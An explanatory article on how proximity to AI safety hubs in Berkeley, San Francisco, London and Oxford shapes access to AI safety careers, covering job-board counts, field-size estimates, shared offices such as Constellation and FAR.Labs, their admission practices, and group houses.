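# How living near the AI safety hubs in Berkeley, San Francisco, London and Oxford affects access to AI safety careers

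## Where are the AI safety hubs, and how much of the field is in them?

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, someone misuses it, or companies and governments manage it badly. The profession is small and young, and much of it is in a few places, above all the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Many of the people who fund projects, mentor newcomers and hire are there too, so anyone who wants to enter the field from elsewhere has to decide whether to move. People in the field disagree about how much moving helps, and most of the evidence is personal testimony and programmes' accounts of their own results.

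A hub is a city or district with enough AI safety employers, funders, mentors and shared offices that people move there to work in the field. Berkeley, San Francisco and London are hubs today. Oxford was one for years but fits the definition less well now. Washington has become a hub for policy work.

### What the work is, and who pays for it

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves. Alignment researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and control researchers design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Governance covers research and advice on laws, standards and company policies, and some advocacy. Both fields also need generalists, who do operations,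 programme management or community work.

Job adverts give a rough idea of the mix of skills the field hires for. Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) covers AI safety and security postings from March 2023 to March 2026 on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Research skills appear in 43% of the postings, policy in 24%, software engineering in 21% and operations in 19%. The shares overlap because one posting can have several skill labels.

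Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own safety staff. Governments began doing so in 2023, most visibly Britain's, which set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. Most of the rest of the field (independent research groups, training programmes, shared offices) depends on philanthropy. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, is a fair example of a donor-funded group. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its spending for the year as $11.9 million, about 60% of it on staff, and lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its donors.

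Many of the field's founders, donors and early employees came from two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement to do the most good with one's money and career, and 80,000 Hours grew out of it. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website about reasoning and the risks of AI. Both communities had settled in particular cities before there were many AI safety jobs, and employers followed them there.

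### Berkeley and San Francisco

The two organisations that did most to establish the Bay Area cluster both began elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest group devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, started in Atlanta in 2000 under another name and ended up in Berkeley. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, started in New York and moved to San Francisco. People in the community used to attribute the cluster to where its founders happened to live. Others have replied that donors are the better explanation, because MIRI and GiveWell moved to be near their funders.

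Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, grew out of GiveWell and so also settled in San Francisco. According to its advert for a *(Senior) Policy Advisor* in Washington, its headquarters are in San Francisco, and the staff who focus on the US government live around Washington.

Other groups then gathered around MIRI in Berkeley. The Center for Applied Rationality opened there, the team that runs LessWrong settled there, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic research group, opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. A second wave came around 2021. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 2021 as the founding year of Redwood Research (known for AI control), the Alignment Research Center, the mentoring fellowship MATS, and Constellation, a research centre that houses other organisations.

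OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters across the bay in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Stanford are within an hour's drive. Their presence is a third explanation for the cluster, and perhaps the most durable one, because somebody who wanted to work alongside the builders of the most capable systems would have chosen the Bay Area even if MIRI had stayed in Georgia. Berkeley therefore leans towards nonprofits and technical alignment, and San Francisco towards companies and money, though people often move between the two cities.

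### Oxford, and the move to London

Oxford became a hub through the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at the university in 2005. For more than a decade, FHI was one of very few places that paid scholars to think about the risks of advanced AI. GovAI started as a programme inside FHI. Effective altruism also took shape in Oxford, where 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism began.

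FHI closed in April 2024. By the institute's account, the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

A year later, in April 2025, GovAI also left Oxford, moving its UK office to King's Cross in central London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. GovAI says it moved for access to the people it wants to reach, and describes the new office as a "central node" in AI governance, with a visitors' programme and regular events. Its account of its own move is naturally favourable, but it did grow, ending 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30. It also built its operations team to support as many as 30 more over the coming years.

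GovAI's next expansion is in Washington, D.C. It ran its first fellowship there in October 2025, planned a larger one for the summer of 2026, and named a bigger presence in the city as a theme for the year. Washington already had a cluster of policy organizations, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which helps place technical experts in government.

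Oxford still has its university researchers and a few nonprofits with roots there. But FHI and GovAI, the employers that gave outsiders a reason to move to the city for AI safety work, are no longer there. London gained AISI, new research groups and a shared office in 2023, and became the British hub.

### How large the field is

McAleese estimates that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 (300 technical, 100 non-technical) and about 1,100 in 2025 (600 and 500). Two half-time people count as one FTE. McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations, more than fifty of which date from 2021 or later.

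The near-tripling may overstate the field's growth. McAleese also fitted growth curves to the new data, which rise by 21% a year for technical staff and roughly 30% for non-technical staff. Projecting back from 2025 at those rates gives around 340 technical and 230 non-technical people in 2022, or 570 in all. By that estimate, the field about doubled, and part of the apparent jump comes from a more thorough search the second time. But the curves cover 2010 to 2025, and non-technical growth sped up around 2023, so the true figure for 2022 could be nearer the original 400.

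A CHAI researcher who read the analysis raised a more basic objection, that the total counts only people at AI safety organisations. It misses many academics who work on safety without using the label or belonging to one of these organisations. The first version of the list also left out many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. The CHAI researcher thought CHAI's entry of 10 FTEs should have been about 18. McAleese accepted that the total was a proxy.

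The list also overcounts. It counts 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work related to the governance of transformative AI. The CHAI researcher expected the undercount to be the larger error, which seems right given how many universities there are.

University groups are far more spread out than nonprofits. Those McAleese listed include teams at MIT, New York University, Wisconsin–Madison, Massachusetts Amherst and Peking University, none of them in a hub. If the people missing from the total are mostly academics and mostly outside the usual networks, the hubs have a smaller share of everyone who works on AI safety than of the well-known organisations.

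A better count may come from MATS, which paid a contractor in the spring of 2026 to find every organisation in the field and establish its headcount and yearly spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) leave out the findings, which the contractor expected MATS to publish in a formal report later that year, but explain why the field is hard to count. Some people hold senior or advisory positions at several organisations, often because they had funded them, so a simple sum of headcounts includes them more than once. Contractors appear in no organisation's headcount. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages expenses for 26 research groups, not all of which work on AI. The research was also done just before a wave of new funding in 2026, so the totals may be too low by the time they are published.

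### How many of the jobs are in the hubs

The earliest usable count of vacancies by city is in a comment on the LessWrong question *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*. A job-seeker had complained there that nearly every suitable post seemed to require a move to the Bay Area or London, and someone replied with figures from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of 112 roles tagged AI safety and policy, 61 (54%) were in San Francisco, which presumably includes Berkeley, 16 (14%) were in London, and 35 (31%) were elsewhere or remote. The count dates from about March 2023, since a related LessWrong post, *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, links to a comment in the same thread from 24 March 2023.

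The complaint was a little exaggerated, then, but not by much. About two-thirds of the listed jobs were in the two places.

The market has grown since. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), its job board listed an average of 63 new AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, with a record in January 2025. The board's employer directory shows where the newer jobs are by region, but not by city. A copy from after Open Philanthropy changed its name lists 45 organisations tagged AI safety and policy, excluding two collections of miscellaneous policy posts. Many are listed in more than one region, so the rows below overlap. The last two columns give lower and upper bounds on the number of vacancies in each region. The lower bound counts vacancies only at employers listed solely in that region, while the upper bound includes every employer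 listed there.

| Region | Organisations (of 45) | Vacancies, lower figure (of 248) | Vacancies, higher figure (of 248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 22 | 94 (38%) | 153 (62%) |
| US East Coast | 15 | 15 (6%) | 46 (19%) |
| UK | 11 | 49 (20%) | 68 (27%) |
| Europe outside the UK | 6 | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| Remote, worldwide | 16 | 15 (6%) | 52 (21%) |

Thirty of the 45 organisations list the West Coast, the UK or both. All but nine list at least one of the West Coast, the East Coast and the UK. Of the 16 that offer remote work worldwide, 12 also list a region, so most of them offer remote work alongside an office. The other four, Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum, list only remote work.

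The Bay Area's 54% share in 2023 falls within the current West Coast range, so these figures don't suggest that its share has fallen. The UK's current share looks higher than London's 14% in 2023, which would fit London's growth after 2022. Both comparisons are uncertain because the West Coast includes Seattle and Los Angeles, the UK includes Oxford and Cambridge, and the 29 British and American government vacancies cover biosecurity as well as AI.

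The regional labels are rough in other ways. The directory lists Anthropic and OpenAI only under the West Coast and Google DeepMind only under the UK. But *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, an older post on Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, lists San Francisco and London as the main job locations for the three companies between them, with further offices and some remote work. Those companies account for 95 of the 248 vacancies, so a handful of London jobs at Anthropic would shift the shares noticeably. The directory also puts ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, under Europe outside the UK. It gives no vacancy figure for 16 of the 45 organisations, including AISI, which posted 215 roles on the board in the three years that Zurek studied.

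The sample probably overstates the hubs' share of the field. Zurek found 540 organisations behind the 3,654 postings, most of them unfamiliar even to someone working on how the field recruits, while the directory shows only a few dozen that 80,000 Hours has chosen to feature. 80,000 Hours says it may also see nonprofit jobs more readily than others, because it is a nonprofit that works closely with other nonprofits. Doctoral places and postdoctoral posts reach applicants mostly through departments and individual professors, and Zurek classed only 229 of the postings, about 6%, as academic.

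In July 2026 the board's staff stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, a decision that 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes to the speed of AI progress. A city's share of the whole board will therefore differ before and after that date for reasons unrelated to AI safety hiring, but its share of the AI category should still be comparable.

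Unadvertised jobs, however, are probably more concentrated in the hubs than those on the board. Zurek notes that employers fill many positions in closed rounds, and expects leadership and senior posts to be heavily under-represented on the board. Nobody knows where those jobs are, but an employer who hires without advertising has to start from people already within reach, which for most of these organisations means people in Berkeley, San Francisco or London.

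## What do the shared offices offer, and who decides who gets in?

In Berkeley, many of the people employers would think of first are based in a few shared offices. In AI safety, a coworking space is an office that several organisations share with independent researchers, who usually get in by application or invitation. The largest in Berkeley is Constellation. According to its 2025 job advert *Site Operations Lead*, it takes up four floors of a downtown building. FAR.Labs is a smaller office nearby. Lighthaven, also in Berkeley, is a campus of seven buildings that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, mostly rents out for events. London has LISA, which opened in September 2023.

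An earlier Berkeley office, the Lightcone Offices, closed in March 2023. The people who ran it explained frankly whom they had let in and why they were closing it. Nobody has published a comparable account of the offices that are still open.

### What people get besides a desk

All of these offices have provided food. *Programs*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists daily lunch and dinner, seminars and social events at FAR.Labs, alongside desks and monitors. Constellation serves lunch and dinner every weekday. The people who run the offices see the free food as a large part of the offices' purpose. Constellation's May 2025 call for visiting researchers described someone mentioning a project over lunch, getting an idea or an offer of help from across the table, and soon working with that person.

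Constellation says some papers exist only because their authors met there. It features four papers, including one on how language models can pass on traits through hidden signals in data, but it doesn't say which of them began with a meeting at the office, so it's hard to tell how often this happens.

People in the office also hear about new ideas early. Erik Jenner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says in Constellation's *Programs* that he came across many ideas there that later became highly influential. People there probably also hear early about vacancies that employers don't advertise, since someone who eats with the staff of a dozen organisations is more likely to hear about those than someone who relies on a job board. This is an inference, because there is no count of hires that started this way.

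The nearest thing to evidence that the offices help people's careers is a testimonial from Alex Mallen, who works at Redwood Research. He says that without Constellation's Visiting Fellowship, which brings researchers to the office for three to six months, he probably wouldn't have moved to Berkeley long-term or got the job at Redwood, at least not within a year. This is more useful than most testimonials because he says what he thinks would have happened otherwise. But Constellation chose which testimonials to print, and none are from people who didn't benefit from their visit. Scott Alexander, who isn't on Constellation's staff but sometimes works there with the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, gave a milder recommendation in *Open Thread 382* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, calling it a great place to work and meet people.

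People who share an office get to know one another's work well enough to vouch for it. FAR.AI also gives research grants, funded with $12 million from Coefficient Giving. For now it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, citing its limited capacity to evaluate applicants. A researcher who shares an office with such experts should have a better chance of a nomination than a stranger. Yet the four current grants that FAR.AI lists went to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich, so academics can evidently become known to the nominators from a distance. An independent researcher with no university, supervisor or publications probably has more to gain from the office than an academic does.

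### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure opened its offices in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and on related projects in the EA and rationalist communities. Oliver Habryka, who leads the organisation, and his colleague Ben Pace explained their decision to close the offices in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). Most of the post consists of messages they had sent to the offices' users on Slack that January, the longest of which Habryka had drafted the previous October. They were writing to people they knew and did not attempt a formal evaluation.

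Rent was about $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors another $5,000. Habryka guessed that Lightcone's staff time added about $75,000 a year, for a total of roughly $116,000 a month. (A commenter arrived at $185,000 by mistakenly treating the yearly staff cost as monthly.) The team later put the total for the whole period at closer to $3 million, because it had rented two floors for five or six months. It also thought it had paid about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It had started in a WeWork, which let it open within three weeks, and then spent about a year unsure where to move.

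Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices, including guests and people who came only for a party. Around 100 had more or less permanent access, and the monthly cost divided among them was a little over $1,100 each. That may not be much for a funder who believes the work matters, but it's a lot to give to anyone who asks, so somebody had to decide who got access.

Three organisations had their main office there: FAR (now FAR.AI); AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop; and a start-up called Encultured. Independent researchers also worked there, as did participants in MATS (then called SERI MATS), who came for two and a half months.

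#### Who got in

Pace said that he and his colleagues invited people whose work on reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something about as bad) they respected or were excited about. They also invited people and organisations in good standing in effective altruism, along with their staff and affiliates. Good standing could mean widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, or having founded organisations that had got a lot done. They kept out people they thought would put off many of the others, for instance by lacking basic social skills or frightening people, and people they believed had broken important norms, such as those against lying and sexual assault.

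Pace based many of his choices over the final year on people's good standing, and he came to regret it because he no longer thought that the people this let in were there for ethical reasons or had done great work. Selecting people this way also makes it hard to tell how the office affected anyone's career. If a large grant could earn someone a desk, people with desks would have had more grants than people without them even if nobody had met a funder there.

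Admission also depended on factors other than status. When a commenter assumed that the team could filter people as it liked, Pace replied that it had been trying to support the whole EA community. He had regularly tried to welcome people from places with few connections, such as the first EA from a country or organisation, even when he wasn't excited about the person or place. A newcomer from a country with no AI safety scene might therefore have got in slightly more easily than someone equally unknown from California. There are no figures on how many people got in this way.

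Habryka wrote that he had felt strong social pressure to exclude interesting but slightly socially awkward people from the office, that he had given in, and that this had probably been a terrible mistake. He doesn't say who applied the pressure or how many people it affected, but there is little reason to doubt that it happened, because he was criticising his own conduct in front of the people who had benefited from it. An office can therefore turn applicants away for reasons that are unrelated to research and that no published rule would mention.

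Habryka also thought the offices had entrenched a social hierarchy that wasn't based on anything he cared about. After Lightcone and Constellation opened and more money and status came into the field, he began to worry about being left out of some inner circle, although he was generally well informed about what went on. He was one of the best-connected people in Berkeley, so people outside the offices presumably felt no better.

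#### Why they closed

Admission was only part of the reason. Habryka had thought the offices were valuable because they helped the EA, rationalist and AI safety communities grow, and he had believed those communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had doubted this for some time, and his doubts grew much stronger when FTX, whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022. He feared that some alignment research had helped AI companies make money and race each other. He also reported that many alignment researchers thought more clearly away from Berkeley. Part of his worry was that the offices were good at strengthening a community he no longer trusted, and none of his reasons imply that they failed the people who used them.

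Pace doubted that the offices worked as places to collaborate. He thought that few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together, and that users had not invested much in one another. He named some exceptions, including a series of maths talks and the researchers working on shard theory (an account of how training forms a system's values), and guessed that an office covers too little of people's lives. He would have preferred something closer to a continuing festival, with workshops and retreats, and a small office for independent researchers. One interviewee told him it was often hard to tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or was trying to work out how people got rewarded, since both kinds of newcomer asked much the same questions.

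Pace spent a lot of time in the office and had good reason to want it to succeed, so his judgement deserves some weight. However, he says he wrote it quickly, and he was arguing for closing the office. He had also just interviewed the heads of the three resident organisations and 13 other users, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects he hadn't known about. He doesn't list them, but he had apparently missed some of what went on there.

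One of the MATS participants described such an effect in the comments. They felt they were learning more than three times as fast as in an earlier environment with no alignment people, because they could talk to many alignment researchers and aspiring researchers. This is one person's subjective estimate, and someone with good colleagues elsewhere, or even a lively group of peers online, might have gained far less.

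Both accounts could easily be right. A newcomer can learn a lot at lunch without ever starting a project with the people there, and may need that learning more than collaborators. Senior researchers, who already have collaborators, may get less from a shared office while doing much of the teaching.

When the Lightcone Offices closed in March 2023, the organisations based there do not seem to have been without an office for long. A commenter understood that they had raised money for a new one within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders, and FAR.AI opened FAR.Labs that same month. Independent researchers may have found it harder to get a place. FAR AI's *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space*, written about six months later, describes an office with around 30 members, mostly from four organisations, that was looking for "perhaps a handful" of independent members. Some of Lightcone's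 users probably went to Constellation instead.

### Constellation

Constellation has since grown well beyond the size of the Lightcone Offices. It reported more than 100 people a week in its shared workspace in May 2025, and more than 200 in a June 2026 job advert, *Program Coordinator (UX)*. Hundreds more come for short visits each year. They belong to dozens of organisations, including nonprofits, universities, companies and governments. Staff of Redwood Research, the forecasting group Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, praise the office in Constellation's publicity. Alexander described Constellation in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406* as a building that houses much of the Bay Area's AI safety ecosystem.

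Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a 2025 advert for one of its paid programmes, promised fellows access to a network of about 150 participants. This is best understood as the size of the community a fellow would join, whose members they could sit with at meals and seminars or ask for half an hour of their time. Each fellow is assigned a mentor separately, and nobody in the network has undertaken to hire anyone. A network of 150 would be roughly one in seven of McAleese's total of about 1,100 people in the whole field, though the true share is probably lower because of the academics missing from that total.

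Many people at Constellation never applied to it for a desk. Its *Research Program Manager* advert, also from 2025, mentions research organisations that Constellation hosts, a residency for individual researchers, its own Visiting Fellows, and outside programmes such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows. Someone may get into the building because Redwood hired them or a partner programme selected them, so employers and fellowship selectors, as well as Constellation's staff, control entry.

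For everyone else, Constellation's published rule is that ongoing access goes to "established individuals and organizations in our network" whose work fits its mission and benefits from being near the others. People who aren't yet established or in the network therefore can't get ongoing access to an office where they could build professional connections. Short visits are open more widely, to people working in AI safety and security and to experienced professionals from other industries who want to contribute.

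Constellation's staff decide who gets in. In the 2026 advert, the new programme coordinator's duties include helping to evaluate membership applications, "considering fit and theory of change". A theory of change is an account of how someone's work would lead, step by step, to the result they want, in this case safer AI. Fit is much vaguer, and could cover anything from a research topic to the kind of social ease that Habryka came to regret selecting for. There's no evidence that Constellation turns people away for being awkward, but applicants can't tell from these criteria whether it does.

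Constellation also seeks people out. Its *Program Manager, Hosting* (2025) describes a manager who finds promising participants through direct outreach, relationships with key organisations and community networks, handles unsolicited requests and applications, and introduces people to others once they are in. Researchers unknown to those networks have to make a case in writing, while someone already known there may be invited without asking.

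The staff come largely from the same community. Nicole Ross, interim chief executive of Constellation Institute, the nonprofit that runs the office, previously led the team that convenes people and had worked at GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to the institute. Her colleagues have worked at MATS, GovAI and AISI. This background helps them judge applicants' work, and it also means they will often know the people in the field who recommend an applicant.

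### FAR.Labs and Lighthaven

FAR.Labs has the more open published admission rule. It invites applications from individuals and organisations "committed to advancing trustworthy & secure AI", and doesn't require them to be established or known to anyone. Visitors can stay free for up to four weeks. Members who stay longer pay a fee that FAR.AI sets to cover the office's running costs. The 2023 announcement described the office as breaking even or making a slight loss, with the aim that members would eventually cover its full cost. Places were limited, since FAR.AI wanted 40 to 50 members at the time.

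A fee excludes people who can't afford it, but it can make the admission decision less personal. A researcher who had worked at the Lightcone Offices since shortly after they opened argued in the comments that a free office always has a queue, so the people in charge have to refuse many applicants, and places go by status. Even a heavily subsidised fee for members or their guests would mean fewer refusals.

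Lightcone reached a similar view. It had bought an old hotel in Berkeley, the Rose Garden Inn, and first meant to move the offices there, but instead renovated it and opened it as Lighthaven, which mostly hosts events and programmes. When Lightcone began taking bookings, it quoted about $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, and $25 to $75 per person for parties. It could charge more to customers whose alternatives were expensive, and it gave discounts of up to 100% to projects it thought would make the world better.

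When asked later why it had closed one Berkeley space and then put so much effort into another, the Lightcone team said that charging had made the social dynamics "a lot less weird and sycophantic" and that Lighthaven brought in more people from neighbouring communities. Lighthaven had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, and the team expected that number to grow very slowly. The residents are therefore a more select group than the Lightcone Offices ever had, but the campus as a whole is easier to enter, because anyone can buy a ticket to a public event. The team still uses personal judgement to decide who gets a discount or a permanent place.

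| Way in | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation, ongoing access | Established people and organisations in its network | Staff judge fit and theory of change |
| Constellation, short visit | People in AI safety and security, and experienced professionals from other industries | By arrangement with staff |
| Constellation, Visiting Fellowship | People working full-time on AI safety | Three to six months in person; travel, housing and meals but no stipend |
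| FAR.Labs, visit | Individuals and organisations committed to trustworthy and secure AI | Free for up to four weeks |
| FAR.Labs, membership | The same | A fee to cover running costs |
| Lighthaven, events | Guests of whoever books the venue | The organiser sets the price and the guest list |
| Lighthaven, permanent place | 10 to 20 people, including Lightcone's staff | Lightcone chooses |

### Getting in without contacts

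An unknown researcher who can afford a month in Berkeley should probably try FAR.Labs first. A visit is free and doesn't require a fellowship, and four weeks of lunches is long enough to meet people who might later support an application for a longer stay. Visitors still have to pay for travel and housing, which is the main obstacle for many people.

Constellation's Visiting Fellowship removes most of that cost. Anyone can sign up to hear when applications open, and Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* encourages people who are unsure whether they fit to apply anyway. The call also reaches people outside the network. In May 2025, the University of Southern California's engineering school sent it to doctoral students in a computer science newsletter. More than 100 researchers spent three months or longer at Constellation as visiting fellows in 2024, a large intake compared with the size of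 the network.

However, the fellowship suits people who have already started working on AI safety. Fellows must work on it full-time, be in the office about three days a week, and stay no more than six months in any two years. In 2025 Constellation described the ideal candidate as someone who already had funding and either a mentor or enough experience to work without one. It asks applicants to mention if money is a barrier, and may arrange a paid residency or help them look for funding.

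Anyone may also refer a candidate by emailing the researcher's name, contact details and a reason they would fit. A professor with no links to Berkeley could do this, though Constellation's staff would presumably learn more from a referrer they recognised. An applicant without a referrer can still address Constellation's public criteria by explaining how the work is meant to reduce the risk from AI and what being in the building would add to it.

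People who aren't ready for any of this can start with events. Constellation has run Unsupervised Learning, a day of talks and one-to-one meetings that outsiders could register for, and Lighthaven hosts ticketed conferences. In San Francisco, a community space called Mox gives staff of partner organisations free access twice a month, which helps only people who already have a job in the field.

Generalists can also work for the office itself. Constellation advertised its 2026 programme coordinator job as entry-level, with a salary of $105,000 to $133,000 a year, and listed regular contact with AI safety researchers as a benefit. The 2025 hosting job offered visa sponsorship. Both jobs were full-time in Berkeley, and both would have given someone who had arrived without contacts a say in who got in next.

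## What do group houses and hub social life add, and what do they cost?

Many of the people who eat lunch together in these offices also live together in group houses, which are shared homes whose residents know one another through the AI safety, rationalist or effective altruism communities. A group house can give a newcomer cheaper rent and some contacts. It can also leave someone with the same few people as housemates, friends and colleagues, so that trouble in one relationship spreads to the others.

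The best count of group houses comes from *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a post that a MIRI employee wrote in late 2020 about whether the rationalist community should leave Berkeley. It estimates that there were about 30 houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco before the pandemic. With five people to a house and half the community living in group houses, that gives nearly 400 rationalists in the Bay Area, which the author thought was probably low. Many of them didn't work on AI, and the count predates most of the field's growth.

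### How the houses work

Someone starting a group house can look for the property first or the people first. Jen Baik has done both, and describes them in *The EA case for an EA Group House* (2026), which draws on houses in New York and San Francisco. For the first house, The Celery, Baik searched for places with at least four bedrooms near public transport. For the second, Baik first found two interested people, and they searched together. Baik suggests getting about half the residents to commit, then choosing a place and advertising the other rooms. The adverts went to EA and rationalist Facebook groups and to friends of friends, and Baik interviewed the people who replied and picked those who seemed likeable.

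In Berkeley, the hard part of starting a group house is often getting the lease. An older guide, *Tips for Starting Group Houses*, describes how the founder of a Berkeley house called the property manager within an hour of seeing the advert and handed over a stack of rental agreements and credit reports. Another person offered a down payment while the founder was still there, but the founder got the house, at $200 to $300 less per room than similar places. Someone who has just arrived from abroad has no American credit report and would probably do better to join an existing house.

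Joining a group house doesn't require knowing anybody, at least at first. *How to Get Housing in Berkeley* has included a form since 2025, and the answers go to managers of Berkeley group houses, who get in touch if they have a room for the requested dates. The guide twice invites readers to get in touch about openings and to "have a low bar to asking". It also lists a Facebook housing board and EA Houses, a couch-surfing scheme for effective altruists. *Bay Area Rationalist Housing* is a shared form on which people offer or request rooms, couches and guest beds, and everyone who fills it in can see the other entries. *Berkeley group house spots open* advertised places in one EA house, with a one-minute form and stays of up to eight months. Residents of group houses still choose whom to accept.

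Knowing the residents of an older house can also save money. Sam Anschell, commenting on Baik's guide, described a four-bedroom flat in San Francisco that was listed at $6,500 a month in 2022. When the group renting it moved out four years later, the landlord relisted it at $9,000. The rent on Anschell's own flat in the building rose by only about 2% over that time, because California limits annual increases for tenants who stay. Anschell calculated that if the departing group had handed its rooms to friends one at a time, each resident would have saved $7,110 a year. Houses that have done this have some of the cheapest rooms in the city, and their residents choose who moves in.

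Houses that serve the wider AI industry can cost far more. The New York Times' *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side* (2026) describes "hacker houses" for start-up founders and engineers, where a room can cost $10,000 a month and have more than 40 people waiting for it. Tech executives run many of them for profit. They serve a different market from a house of five effective altruists in Berkeley, though the two groups mix socially.

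### How a house can lead to work

Baik got interested in AI safety at home in The Celery. Over a year, a housemate who worked at Epoch AI, Robi Rahman, sometimes talked in the kitchen about his work, urged Baik to read AI 2027 and answered a beginner's questions. Another housemate, who was taking part in an accelerator (a programme that helps new organisations get started), introduced Baik to the people running it, and Baik did generalist work for them and the start-ups they supported. The work gave Baik experience but was unpaid. Baik was on a sabbatical, and a newcomer who needed a salary might have had to turn it down.

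The 2020 post about Berkeley has stronger examples, though they come from the social scene as a whole. Its author and Lightcone's Oliver Habryka had each worked at four rationalist or EA organisations. The author thought this was possible only because so many people in the community lived nearby. Habryka also said he would probably not have started the new version of LessWrong if he hadn't known one person socially. However, both had done well in Berkeley, and people who moved there and found nothing are less likely to appear in a post like this.

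Knowing people socially helps applicants because employers find it easier to vet someone they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that when a stranger applies, he has to find out who they are, but with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". A housemate has seen whether a person finishes things and gets on with others, and can tell an employer.

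Group house residents don't seem to talk about work all the time. Baik says housemates seldom discussed effective altruism, and a commenter who lives in an all-rationalist house says much the same. The benefit probably comes from a few conversations and introductions over a year, so a short stay may be less useful than it sounds.

Even a stay of a few nights can help. Baik's houses put up more than ten travellers, and Baik found that hosting people built steadier connections than meeting them at events. A visitor planning to spend a free month at FAR.Labs could stay in a guest room or on a couch while looking for longer-term housing.

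### What people outside the circle miss

According to *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*, a 2018 account by the founder of a Berkeley community centre, much of the area's socialising happened in group houses, where people invited those they already knew and trusted. The founder had become the contact for people moving to the area but had little to offer them, because most of the interesting conversations happened at private events to which the founder couldn't invite them. The best the founder could do was offer to meet newcomers and then vouch for them. They rarely accepted, and the founder generally never heard from them again.

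REACH was an attempt to fix this with a public space on the ground floor of a building that also contained a rationalist group house. It held three to six events a week and had two guest rooms for people who wanted to stay for a few days or weeks while they met others. Occupancy of the rooms rose from about 25% in March to 75 or 80% in May. But the founder paid the first two months' rent, at $4,500 a month, and failed to get a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, partly because the group had no track record. Donations then just about covered the rent until the landlord raised it to $6,000. Group house dinners don't need anyone to fund and run a public room, which may be why so much happens at them.

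There are more open events now. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a Sunday picnic held by a community organiser, Dony Christie, who chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. A couple of dozen people came from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and protest groups. One had just turned down a job at Amazon for an AI safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Anyone who saw the listing could have joined them. But a newcomer can't get the follow-up conversations from a picnic, such as a remark at breakfast two days later that somebody is about to hire.

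### When home, friends and employer overlap

The field's personal ties extend to its funders. Transformer, a publication whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving is married to the head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also reports that most Bay Area safety researchers have close friends or partners in their own office or at one of the leading AI companies. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that colleagues handled these ties in good faith. Academics often marry each other too, but they don't usually share houses with the people who fund them.

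People starting out are vulnerable when their work, housing and friendships all depend on the same community. A researcher whose grant ends may lose the income that paid the rent, and the housemates they would turn to for comfort may be friends of the person who declined to renew it. Someone who leaves an organisation on bad terms may still have to eat dinner with its staff. It is unknown how often this happens, and many people change jobs without losing friends or housing.

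A large city makes it easier to leave an employer without also having to move or find new friends. The 2020 post calls this having "lines of retreat" and quotes Adam Scholl's point that the Bay Area offers it because there are so many well-paid jobs, especially for programmers. The post uses this as an argument against MIRI's idea of moving to rural New Hampshire, where there would have been nothing for rationalists except MIRI. The author and some housemates went through everyone they knew and could think of only five people who might follow MIRI there. The Bay Area probably gives less protection to governance researchers, whose skills fewer companies there want, and to foreigners whose right to stay depends on one employer.

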